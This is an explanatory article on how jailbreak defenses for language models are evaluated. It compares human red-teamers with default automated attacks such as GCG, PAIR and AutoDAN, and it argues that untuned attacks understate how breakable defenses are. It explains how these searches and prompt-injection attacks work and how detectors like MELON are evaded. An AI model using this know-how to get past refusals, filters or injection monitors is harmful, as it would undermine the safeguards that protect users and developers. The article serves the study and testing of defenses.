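# Default automated attacks as a confound in tests of jailbreak defenses

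## What is measured when a jailbreak defense is tested?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often explain how to do harmful things, such as write malware. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests and often add filters to catch what the training misses. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that the training or filters were meant to prevent. To find out how well a defense works, researchers attack it, either with people who write prompts by hand (human red-teaming) or with algorithms that search for prompts automatically. The two methods often produce very different results, with people getting through defenses that stop nearly all automated attacks. The difference may come partly from the attackers themselves and partly from how much effort researchers put into setting up the algorithms.

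Many of the same researchers study prompt injection, in which text planted in data a model reads makes it act against its user's intent. For instance, an assistant that summarizes email may open a message in which a stranger has hidden instructions to forward the user's files. The attacker is an outsider working against the user, rather than a user working against the developer as in a jailbreak, and the damage is typically leaked data or an unauthorized action.

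Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, sort the defenses they examined into four kinds. Prompting defenses add instructions around the input. One of them, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted data so that the model keeps to its task. Training defenses train the model further on attacks the developers generated. Filters leave the model unchanged and use a separate classifier to check the input or output, and the system replaces whatever the classifier flags with a stock refusal. Hidden checks depend on something the attacker presumably does not know. Data Sentinel, for example, gives a detector model the incoming text and a secret key, with instructions to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the detector does not return the key, the text has evidently changed the detector's behavior, and the system rejects the text.

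### Behaviors, judges and the success rate

A test needs a list of things the model should not do. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, supplied what has become a standard one, with 510 harmful behaviors. Two hundred are plain requests, 100 come with a passage of context, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 110 include an image. For a behavior y, an attack g produces test cases x₁ to x_N, the target model f answers each of them, and a judge c (a person or a model) marks every answer 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failed one. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average mark:

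ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

With one test case per behavior, the average over the whole list is the share of behaviors for which the attack obtained the forbidden result. The defense enters this formula only through f. The formula also includes the attack and the judge, so changing either can change this share even if the defense stays the same.

Early judges were crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), one of the first tests of jailbreak defenses, used a rule from earlier work that counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about thirty stock refusal phrases. This rule counts a page of nonsense as a jailbreak and misses a full answer that happens to include the word "illegal". Mazeika and colleagues found that such phrase-matching agreed with human labels about 70% of the time. Their own judge, a 13-billion-parameter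 Llama 2 model they trained for the purpose, agreed 93.2% of the time. It counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tries to do the forbidden thing, even if the code it writes would not run, so that a model is not scored as safe because it is incompetent.

A judge that agrees closely with human labels on one set of answers may not do so on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers that several attacks had drawn from four models, and found the judges on average only slightly better than chance. The sample was harder to judge than a normal test because it included only answers that another automated judge had already called harmful, leaving out the easy refusals that make up most of a normal test. Judge errors matter most for attacks that try thousands of times per behavior, since each try is another chance for the judge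 to make a mistake in the attacker's favor. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that a dedicated classifier recognized 97% of the real successes, while three general chat models acting as judges recognized between 6% and 65%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what such errors do to a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Then

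expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In their example, an attack truly succeeds half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the expected ASR is 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge more often mistakes failures for successes on the first and successes for failures on the second. The same can happen between two attacks on one model, for instance if one tends to produce garbled replies that the judge misreads.

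How successes are counted matters at least as much. If a single try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% when p = 1% and K = 392. Chouldechova and colleagues take that K from a published comparison in which the rival attack got only one scored answer per behavior. They also put 160 unaltered questions to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of the questions without any attack. The questions came from *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which had measured 31% on the same model with a single try. Some of the questions are harmless, which raises both figures, but most of the difference between them comes from counting a question as a success if any of its 50 tries succeeds.

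### How the algorithms search

Any test also assumes a threat model, which specifies the attacker's knowledge, access and resources. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be text alone or include the model's probabilities. Human red-teamers usually see only the text, as ordinary chatbot users do.

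Automated attacks fall into three main families, of which gradient-guided search is the one that needs white-box access. Its standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the user's request as it stands and appends a suffix, a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that need not make sense to a reader. The algorithm needs an objective, a quantity to push up or down, and real harmfulness is hard to compute. GCG uses a stand-in: the probability that the reply begins with a chosen opening, one that agrees to help and restates the request. The reasoning is that a model which has started by agreeing will probably carry on. Write t₁ to t_H for the tokens of that opening and x for the whole input, suffix included. The token-forcing loss is the negative log-probability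 of the opening:

L(x) = −log p(t₁ … t_H | x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The loss is about 6.9 if the model assigns the opening a probability of one in a thousand, and about 0.7 if the probability is one in two. The loss doesn't depend on anything the model writes after the opening, which is why other researchers have looked for replacements for it.

The search itself is a loop of proposing, scoring and keeping:

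1. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist, for each position in the suffix, the 256 replacement tokens that look most likely to lower the loss.
2. It draws 512 single-token changes at random from the shortlist and runs the model on each to get the exact loss.
3. It keeps the change with the lowest loss and begins again.

For a suffix of 20 tokens, the shortlist holds 5,120 possible changes, and each step tries 512 of them. The usual run of 500 steps therefore evaluates 256,000 candidates for one behavior. Mazeika and colleagues put the time at 20 minutes per test case for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-center graphics chip. At that rate, the 400 text behaviors in HarmBench would occupy one chip for more than five days, and trying ten different settings would take close to two months. This helps explain why many people run the attack as published. *Baseline Defenses* did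 so in 2023, using the default hyperparameters of the original GCG work. A default attack is one run with its published settings and objective, without regard to the defense.

Papers report very different success rates for GCG, even against the same model. Zou and colleagues reported 56% on Llama 2 7B Chat when they searched for a separate suffix for each behavior. Mazeika and colleagues got 34.5% on the same model with their plain requests. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) reports 2% for GCG on Llama 2. These tests used different behaviors and judges, so the spread can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

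That last paper introduced PAIR, the best-known of a second family of attacks, in which one language model writes prompts for another. An attacker model proposes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacker model uses the score to revise its prompt. PAIR needs only black-box access. When it succeeds, it typically does so within several dozen queries. Its success rate in the paper was 50% on the two GPT models and 73% on Gemini. TAP, a similar method, explores several lines of revision at once and prunes the weak ones.

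The third family of attacks uses evolutionary search. *AutoDAN* (2023) starts with human-written jailbreaks, then varies and recombines them over many generations, keeping those that score best. *AutoDAN* reports that its genetic algorithm does poorly against Llama 2 when the model has a robust system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

All three families have grown since. *Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 descendants of GCG alone. Standard toolkits include only some of these methods, sometimes in weaker versions. Some attacks originally used commercial models as prompt writers or evaluators. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues replaced these models in HarmBench with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, and they acknowledge that this can make the attacks less effective.

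The choice of attack can determine whether a defense appears to work. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model, R2D2, against suffixes that GCG kept updating during training. GCG then succeeded on 5.5% of behaviors, but PAIR succeeded on 48% and TAP on 60.8%. Testing with GCG alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. The team left filters and other add-on defenses out of their large comparison because they thought each needs an attack designed for it. They held that a ready-made set of attacks can more easily measure the robustness of defenses built into the model. Their R2D2 result suggests that this depends heavily on which attacks the set includes.

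### The confound

Suppose a gardener compares two fertilizers by spreading one on a sunny bed and the other on a shady bed, and the plants in the sunny bed grow taller. She cannot tell whether the fertilizer or the sunlight made them grow taller, because both differed between the beds. Sunlight is a confound here, meaning a second factor that differs between the groups along with the one being studied and also affects the result.

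Tests of jailbreak defenses compare human attackers with algorithms, but the comparison is confounded by whether the attacker adapts to the defense. Human red-teamers adapt without being told to. They read a refusal, guess what triggered it and try something else. The 2023 GCG paper by Zou and colleagues contains a small example. For the behaviors on which the automated attack had failed against GPT-3.5, one member of the team reworded the requests by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of the reworded requests worked.

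According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers who test a defense mostly reuse a fixed list of old attack prompts or run a generic algorithm such as GCG with little compute, without adapting the attack to the defense. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) made the gap between human and automated attacks widely known. It compared six automated attacks, run with HarmBench's default settings, with experienced red-teamers who could change tactics at will. The red-teamers did better against every defense. Their advantage could be due to human ingenuity, the freedom to adapt, or both.

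Adaptation comes in degrees, and GCG adapts somewhat, since it runs a new search against each target's weights. To separate the two factors, a study would also have to test algorithms that someone has adapted to the defense and human attacks that stay fixed. HarmBench includes a rough version of the fixed human attack, a set of jailbreak templates that people had previously written and posted online. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the templates succeeded on 0.8% of behaviors and GCG on 32.5%. Against Vicuna 7B, a model with weaker safeguards, the templates succeeded on 39% and GCG on 65.5%. The order was reversed on R2D2, which was trained against GCG, with 13.6% for the templates and 5.5% for GCG. GCG did better on the two ordinary models, but this comparison is also uneven, because only GCG could adapt to its target.

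## What did the main human-versus-automated study compare?

Li and colleagues published their comparison in August 2024. Most of them worked at Scale AI, which sells training data and red-teaming to AI developers. Human red-teamers and six automated attacks tried to elicit the same 240 behaviors, taken from HarmBench's test set. Some were plain requests, and others came with a passage of context. The team left out the copyright questions.

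All four defenses in the study modify Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta:

- RR (representation rerouting), better known as circuit breakers, trains the model so that its internal processing derails when it starts to produce something harmful.
- LAT (latent adversarial training) disturbs the model's internal activations during training and teaches it to refuse anyway.
- DERTA teaches the model to break off and refuse even partway through a harmful answer.
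- CYGNET is a closed model from the company Gray Swan AI that also uses circuit breaking.

The team excluded defenses trained against one particular attack, such as R2D2, and added no filters. The results therefore don't extend to filtered systems.

### The human side

The red-teamers worked through a chat interface, much as a user of ChatGPT does. They could not see the model's internals or probabilities, edit its earlier replies or write the beginning of its answer for it. They could talk to the model for as many turns as they liked and choose among three temperatures (settings for how random the replies are). Each behavior went through up to four stages:

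1. A red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to obtain the behavior, and then rated the attempt as failed, partially successful or fully successful.
2. After a partial success, another red-teamer started from scratch with a fresh 30 minutes and no information about the earlier attempt.
3. A reviewer checked the attempts rated fully successful. If the reviewer rejected one, a new red-teamer tried from scratch, and a different reviewer checked the result.
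4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whatever the reviewers had approved, and the team discarded anything it rejected.

A behavior could therefore receive up to 90 minutes of attack time. Successful attacks were quicker, with averages ranging from 12.6 minutes on DERTA to 17.3 minutes on LAT. At least six red-teamers worked on each defense, and the vast majority had tested three or more leading models before release. They also had a catalogue of tactics that Scale had built over dozens of commercial projects.

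### The automated side

Three of the six algorithms were GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. The others were AutoPrompt, GPTFuzzer and Zero-Shot. AutoPrompt is a relative of GCG that selects its candidate tokens differently. GPTFuzzer uses a language model to vary existing jailbreak templates. In Zero-Shot, a language model writes prompts for the behavior without optimizing them against the target, so the attack cannot adapt to a defense.

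Of the six automated attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt had access to the model's weights, and the other four used only its outputs. All six had to succeed in a single turn. Li and colleagues ran them with the default hyperparameters of HarmBench v1.0 against every defense. They left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack that they considered close to their human setup, because its code was not yet available.

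They also pooled the six results, counting a behavior as broken if any algorithm elicited it. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Defense | Human red-teamers | Six automated attacks, pooled | AutoDAN | AutoPrompt | GCG | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | Zero-Shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
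| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 29.6 | 23.8 | 35.0 | 34.2 | 29.6 | 16.2 |
| CYGNET (automated figures from its developers) | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no figure | 0.0 | no figure | 0.0 | no figure |

The gap between people and the pooled algorithms is 43.4 percentage points on RR, 65.4 on LAT and 19.6 on DERTA. On LAT, people elicited 181 of the 240 behaviors and the algorithms elicited 24.

Li and colleagues summarize their results as humans succeeding more than 70% of the time against defenses with reported single-digit attack success rates under automated attack. In their own measurements, only LAT fits that description among the three open defenses. Humans succeeded 51.7% of the time against RR, and five of the six algorithms had success rates above 20% against DERTA.

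The pooled figure is an upper bound only for these six attacks at these settings, though the team calls it an upper bound on automated success. On DERTA, the best single algorithm reached 35.0% and the pool reached 68.3%, so the algorithms often succeeded on different behaviors, and a seventh might have added more. Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% against circuit breakers with an automated attack, so the 8.3% on RR was not an upper bound for algorithms in general.

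One result holds up well whatever caused the gap. The pooled algorithms had similarly low success rates against RR (8.3%) and LAT (10.0%), but people broke LAT far more often than RR. A developer with only the automated scores would have judged the two defenses about equally good.

### Why the CYGNET figures are not comparable

The most striking comparison in the table, 70.4% against 0% for CYGNET, is also the weakest. CYGNET is closed, and Li and colleagues ran no automated attacks on it. They took the zeros from the 2024 paper that introduced circuit breakers, whose authors had tested their own model. That test used the same HarmBench behaviors but possibly a different system prompt, and Li and colleagues caution against comparing the two figures directly. The 2024 paper also reported 7.9% for an attack that edits the model's internal representation of the input. Li and colleagues excluded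 this figure because ordinary users can't access that representation.

CYGNET's public chat page ends the conversation as soon as the circuit breaker detects harmful content. The red-teamers used the API, a connection for programmers, and the team at first let them continue after the breaker triggered. The team then had them redo submissions to find out which behaviors they could obtain only after a trigger. They obtained 169 behaviors without triggering the breaker and another 17 only after triggering it. The human figure in the table includes only the 169, which is the right number for a user of the chat page, though the red-teamers had more chances to find those behaviors than such a user would.

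### The unlearning experiment

Machine unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a model so that a jailbreak can't bring it out. Li and colleagues applied an unlearning method called RMU to the same Llama model and tested it with 43 open questions about biology that could be misused, which they adapted from a multiple-choice test.

People recovered the answer 39.6 percentage points more often than the best single algorithm and 25.6 points more often than all six algorithms pooled. The study had only 43 questions, so the 25.6-point difference amounts to 11 questions.

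The team had to change the rules to get this result. The red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so the team lifted the time limit, let them choose their questions and stopped after 240 hours in total, or more than five and a half hours per question. The team kept the six algorithms at their default settings and did not raise their budget, although they were also failing on most questions. People graded all the answers by hand because HarmBench's judging instructions do not suit technical biology.

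### How the two sides differed

The same thing happened less visibly in the main experiment. Besides one being human and the other automated, the two sides differed in at least eight ways. Four of these differences probably favored the humans, and two probably favored the algorithms.

| Difference | Human red-teamers | Automated attacks | Probably favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Could change approach at any time | HarmBench defaults for every defense | Humans |
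| Knowledge of the defense | Built up over many behaviors | Only the feedback within a run, if any | Humans |
| Turns | As many as fit into 30 minutes | One | Humans |
| Attackers per behavior | One to three people | Six algorithms | Unclear |
| Temperature | Three settings to choose from | Always the likeliest next token | Humans |
| Access | Chat only | Weights and gradients for two of the six | Algorithms |
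| Budget | Limited by time | Limited by steps or queries | Unclear |
| Review | Two people, then GPT-4o | GPT-4o, then one person | Algorithms |

The human and automated budgets are hard to compare because one consists of human labor and the other of computing time. GCG would take about 80 hours on one chip to attack 240 behaviors, at the 20 minutes per test case that Mazeika and colleagues measured. The human procedure allowed at most 360 hours per defense. These times are not wildly different, but people cost far more per hour, and Li and colleagues estimate that human red-teaming is orders of magnitude more expensive overall. They acknowledge that a comparison at equal cost might give a different result.

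Access to model weights should have helped the algorithms considerably. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human red-teamers often miss unnatural but highly effective inputs that white-box attacks discover. GCG had the weights of RR and LAT and still got only 2.9% on each. Something other than a lack of information was limiting it, possibly its settings or its objective.

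Differences in judging cannot explain the gap, because the human jailbreaks were judged more strictly. GPT-4o rejected 5.7% to 11.6% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved, depending on the defense. Without this filter, the human success rate on LAT would have been about 85% instead of 75.4%.

For the automated attacks, GPT-4o judged the responses first, and a person then checked every response it had flagged. The human check was needed because GPT-4o often accepted partial answers, or harmful answers to a different question. Li and colleagues say that a response counted as a success only if both GPT-4o and the person judged it to be one. But the percentages in their table convert to 30 automated successes on RR, 30 on LAT and 404 on DERTA. The total, 464, is the number of automated responses that GPT-4o had flagged before the human check. The published automated success rates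 may therefore include responses that the reviewers rejected. If so, the real gap between human and automated attacks is somewhat wider than the reported one.

### What the red-teamers learned

Tuning and knowledge of the defense are harder to see in the numbers, but Li and colleagues also surveyed the red-teamers about each defense. Their answers describe people changing tactics as they moved from one model to the next:

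- RR tended to collapse into gibberish when certain words came up, and one such reply could spoil the rest of the conversation. Respondents slowed down and chose their vocabulary with more care.
- DERTA was more forgiving. Red-teamers could often bring it back to being helpful after a refusal, so they kept going where they would have started over with RR.
- One red-teamer had relied heavily on a single trick against CYGNET, found LAT almost immune to it and had to work out a different approach.
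- Another found that CYGNET resisted many of the tactics that they had been using on DERTA.

The survey was optional and collected opinions, not success rates for each tactic. One person saw little difference between their tactics on LAT and on other models, and the team found several kinds of tactic that worked on all four defenses. Still, the survey is good evidence that at least some of the red-teamers learned how a particular defense behaved and adapted their attacks to it, which nobody did for the algorithms.

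Red-teamers could also carry what they learned from one behavior to the next. The rule that they got no information about earlier attempts only stopped them from learning from each other on the same behavior. With six people on a defense, each would have made about 40 first attempts against the same model. One respondent said CYGNET was troublesome at first and became increasingly easy once they had worked out what to do. GCG in its standard form starts a new search for every behavior and reuses nothing from earlier ones.

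Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning a HarmBench attack on the test behaviors, and they set aside 100 other behaviors for development. The red-teamers learned on the test behaviors themselves. People probably could not have avoided this, but it is a form of tuning that algorithms are not allowed under the benchmark's rules. The researchers could have used the 100 development behaviors to tune each algorithm to each defense. They kept the defaults, even though Nasr and colleagues point out that existing automated attacks need extensive tuning of their settings.

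### Why the gap cannot be divided

It would be useful to know how many of the 65.4 points on LAT come from human ingenuity, how many from the extra turns and how many from the algorithms' untuned settings. The study can't answer this. Take turns alone, and let s be the success rate that the same six algorithms would have had on LAT with many turns and no other change. Then

75.4 − 10.0 = (75.4 − s) + (s − 10.0)

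The second bracket is the contribution of turns, and the first is the contribution of everything else. Nobody measured s. Turns would account for 5 points of the gap if s were 15% and 50 points if it were 60%, and the published results fit both values equally well.

The human and automated attacks differed in eight ways besides whether a person or an algorithm carried them out. If each of these nine differences has two settings, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations, and the study covers two of them. Many of the others make no practical sense, such as a person computing gradients by hand, but the missing ones include the most informative, such as tuned algorithms or people limited to a single turn. The effects also may not simply add up. Extra turns probably help an attacker who learns from each reply more than one who follows a fixed script, so the share of the difference in results credited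 to turns would depend on what else had already changed.

Li and colleagues mention turns in their title and report that 91.6% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. The conversations they released average between five and six prompts each. But nobody asked the red-teamers to try in one turn, and people who are free to keep talking usually do. The 91.6% therefore does not show how often they would have succeeded with a single message, which the team suggests testing in future work.

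Later work shows that the number of turns can matter even with no human involved. The automated attack in *AutoAdv* (2025) succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared multi-turn conversations with automatically generated single prompts for the same harmful aims. The conversations did better, by up to 44.8 points in the five categories where single prompts had done worst and there was most room for improvement. In both studies, the multi-turn attacks also send more messages, and the *AutoAdv* attack sees the model's replies and revises its approach, so some of the benefit attributed to turns may come from the extra messages and feedback.

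The results in *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) seem to point the other way. The researchers used simple rules to combine the user's messages from each successful human conversation released by Li and colleagues into a single prompt. On GPT-4o and three other models, these prompts succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, up to 17.5 percentage points higher than the original conversations.

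Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, since Ha and colleagues tried three formats for each conversation and took the best result, while the original conversation got one try. Even allowing for that, the result suggests that many of these attacks did not need several turns to work. The turns may have helped mainly in finding the attacks, since the red-teamers used them to learn what the model would respond to, and the packed prompts contain what they learned.

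Uncontrolled differences like these can change the conclusions even when all the attacks are automated. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks whose inventors had tested them with different numbers of turns, retry rules and judges. Under equal conditions, the ranking of the attacks changed substantially, and some methods lost much of their advantage. Since budgets and judges can reorder five fairly similar algorithms, a human-versus-automated comparison in which so much else differed is very unlikely to isolate the effect of human skill.

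### The authors' warning and the later citations

Li and colleagues knew about most of this. In their discussion, they list the different threat models, time limits and judging procedures, and write that the results are not a "one-to-one comparison" and do not show that human red-teaming is superior. Yet in a heading in their results section, they state that human jailbreaks outperform current automated attacks. They report the default settings in their description of the experiment but don't include them among the reasons for caution.

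Two of the study's findings hold whether or not people are better attackers than algorithms. Skilled people with a chat window and half an hour obtained between 51.7% and 87.9% of the harmful behaviors from defenses that their developers had presented as robust. Running six stock attacks at their default settings gave pooled success rates of 8.3% and 10.0% against RR and LAT, which badly underestimated how breakable those defenses were.

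Later descriptions of the study often omit the caution. Scale Labs' own summary calls the automated attacks state-of-the-art, although they used default settings and included Zero-Shot, a method that takes no account of the target model. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Siren*, cite the study as evidence that current defenses are susceptible to dynamic multi-turn strategies, and use this to motivate their own automated multi-turn attack. They may well be right about the defenses, but they attribute the result to the use of multiple turns when it has several other possible causes.

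Ha and colleagues open their paper by comparing the CYGNET figures of 0% for automated attacks and 70.4% for humans, a comparison that Li and colleagues asked readers not to make. They also list AutoPrompt and Zero-Shot among the attacks that scored 0% on CYGNET, though the original table has no figure for either. From these numbers and some for Crescendo, they conclude that human-driven, multi-turn attacks are superior. Crescendo is automated, so its results can support only the claim about multi-turn attacks.

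Nasr and colleagues argue at length that generic attacks make defenses look stronger than they are, and they could have featured the study's gap between human and automated attacks as evidence. Instead, they cite the study only as one of several examples of people regularly coming up with creative jailbreaks, which can be shown without comparing people to algorithms.

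## What makes an attack adaptive, and why does it matter?

In the study by Li and colleagues, the algorithms ran at their default settings while the red-teamers changed tactics as they went. Several steps lie between these two extremes, and researchers use the word "adaptive" loosely for more than one of them. It helps to separate four degrees:

- A fixed attack set is a list of attack prompts that someone collected before the test of the defense and never changed. A file of suffixes that GCG once found for another model would be one.
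- A default attack is an algorithm run as published, without regard to the defense, like GCG in that study.
- A tuned attack keeps the published objective, but someone has optimized its settings for the target, for instance by trying several suffix lengths on development behaviors.
- An adaptive attack has an objective, a search or prompts that someone changed to counter the particular defense. If a filter guards the model, the attacker might make the search lower the filter's score as well as the token-forcing loss.

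The degrees of adaptation describe how much work went into fitting an attack to a defense, which does not always match the attack's strength. Against R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, old human-written templates did better than GCG.

Whether an attack is adaptive also depends on the defense it faces, so an attack designed for one defense is only a default attack when it is reused unchanged against another. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini et al., 2020) found that papers commonly reuse an "adaptive" attack that defeated an earlier defense without considering how to change it for the new one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) requires attackers to build an adaptive attack after the defense is completely specified. If the developers then modify the defense, they need a new attack that accounts for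 the change.

### Two borderline cases

A search that receives only the defended system's replies, with no description of the defense, is a default attack if it runs with its published settings. It keeps the prompts that work, so its final prompts are fitted to the defense, but it would follow the same procedure against any other target.

Such feedback can be enough to break a defense. MELON, a defense against prompt injection, runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarize what the model's tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to an injection. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with a search that used no information about this mechanism, and it succeeded 76% of the time. The success rate rose to 95% when they gave the search full information about the defense.

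Human red-teamers often see only the defender's replies, but their attacks count as adaptive because they can drop their whole approach and invent another. It is less clear whether attacks by a language model with similar freedom count as adaptive. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let such attackers read the defender's replies and change course over 15 rounds. The attack success rate was 0–1% when they scored only the first round and 8.3–19.0% when they scored all 15. Some of this increase probably comes from repetition, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success about 14% of the time without any adaptation.

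The other borderline case is an attacker who knows the defense but keeps the old objective. A clear example comes from attacks on image classifiers, in which an attacker slightly changes an image to create an "adversarial example" that the classifier mislabels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined a classifier of handwritten digits that its developers had retrained with an extra class for manipulated images. When Carlini and Wagner ran their standard attack on the original classifier, the retrained one detected 98.5% of the resulting images. The same attack run directly on the retrained classifier succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more change.

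The attacker had to know about the defense to target the right model, but changed neither the objective nor the method, so this is still a default attack under the definitions above. The threat model covers what the attacker knows about the defense, and the degree of adaptation depends on how the attacker uses that knowledge. GCG was also a default attack in the study by Li and colleagues, because it ran unchanged even though it had access to the weights of the defended models.

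An adaptive attack can also be badly designed. Another detector in Carlini and Wagner's study ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged any image on which the runs disagreed. It caught 75% of the digit images from an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then wrote an objective that included the detector, but the detector still caught 60%. They found that this objective was hard for their algorithm to optimize, so they replaced it with one that required many randomized copies of the classifier to give the same wrong answer. This version succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped at their first adaptive attack, the detector would have looked fairly good.

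### Why one attack gives only a lower bound

A developer who calls a defense robust is making a claim about every attack that the threat model allows, including ones nobody has tried. Let f be the defended model and A the set of allowed attacks. Then

worst-case ASR(f) = max ASR(g, f), taken over all attacks g in A

Any single attack in A has a success rate at or below this maximum so, judge errors aside, a test with one attack gives a lower bound on the worst case. Suppose researchers test two defenses on the same 100 behaviors with three attacks, and no other attack does better:

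| Attack | ASR on defense P | ASR on defense Q |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 5% | 5% |
| Tuned | 8% | 40% |
| Adaptive | 12% | 90% |

A paper that used only the default attack would report 5% for both defenses. That number is correct as a lower bound, but readers can't tell from it which defense is better. P's score is low because P is a strong defense, while Q's is low because the attack is weak.

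Real attackers can also run several attacks and keep whatever works. If the default attack obtains three behaviors on P that the adaptive attack misses, the two together reach 15%. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each input before averaging. Li and colleagues apply the same logic in their pooled figures.

More testing of the same kind does not necessarily bring the bound closer to the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches deliberately and needs only one.

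Developers can unintentionally make the problem worse by tuning a defense against one attack. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe any particular attack as a manageable substitute for the true worst case, and warn that models may end up optimized against the substitute. A team that revises its defense until GCG fails may have made the model safer, or may have only exploited a weakness specific to GCG. Uesato and colleagues adapted gradient-free search methods and cut the accuracy of several published image defenses to near zero.

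Testing an attack on problems known to have a solution helps tell a strong defense from a weak attack. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) did this in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* for the text attacks that existed before GCG. The better of two attacks got the older model GPT-2 to produce toxic words in up to 84% of cases, but at most 8% for Vicuna, a model trained to avoid harmful output. The researchers could not tell from this whether Vicuna's training worked, because the attacks also failed in cases where brute force had confirmed that a successful input existed. They concluded that the attacks were too weak to distinguish robust models from fragile ones.

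Some warning signs take less work to check. Athalye and colleagues list several for image classifiers, including attackers without access to the model's internals doing better than attackers who have it. This is a warning sign because someone with the weights can do everything that someone without them can. LAT shows this sign in the study by Li and colleagues, where people with only a chat window did far better than GCG did with the weights. GCG was therefore far from the best attack that its access allowed.

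### Kerckhoffs's principle

The worst case depends on which attacks are in A, so the evaluator has to decide what the attacker may know. Cryptography's standard answer dates to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". A design that many people use is hard to keep secret, and a leaked design is much harder to replace than a leaked key.

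In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defense's algorithm will stay secret, even if the attacker can't see the model's weights. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find the vector by comparing an output with what it should have been, then subtract it.

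By this standard, the fair figure for MELON is 95%, not 76%. The defense relies partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run, but anyone can read about it in the paper that introduced MELON.

Researchers also disagree about how much computation an attacker may use. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits, such as capping an attack at fewer than several thousand steps. If the same attack eventually breaks two defenses, but takes one second on the first and ten on the second, they do not count the second as more robust. Nasr and colleagues take a similar view of defenses that can be broken with a day of computation on a GPU cluster. This approach is right for finding out whether a defense can be broken, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to know how many attackers will bother. Comparing people with algorithms also requires some common limit on resources.

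Under the 2019 guidelines, an attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the threat model its developers stated for the defense. An attack outside that threat model may still reveal something important, but the developers never claimed to stop it.

### What happened with image classifiers

Research on adversarial examples went through this before chatbots became popular. The usual measure in that field is robust accuracy, the share of images a classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

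In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, including the two described above, and evaded all ten. Six were significantly less effective than believed even against an attacker who wasn't trying to fool them, partly because the original tests used weak attacks. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The detector with the random parts held up best, since fooling it on small color photographs took about five times as much change to the image, though people still could not see the change.

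A year later, Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all presented as robust to attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, which are missing, random or too unstable to follow. An attack guided by such gradients fails to find the images that fool the model, even though they still exist. The team broke six of these seven defenses completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples, and the team could not reduce their claimed robustness.

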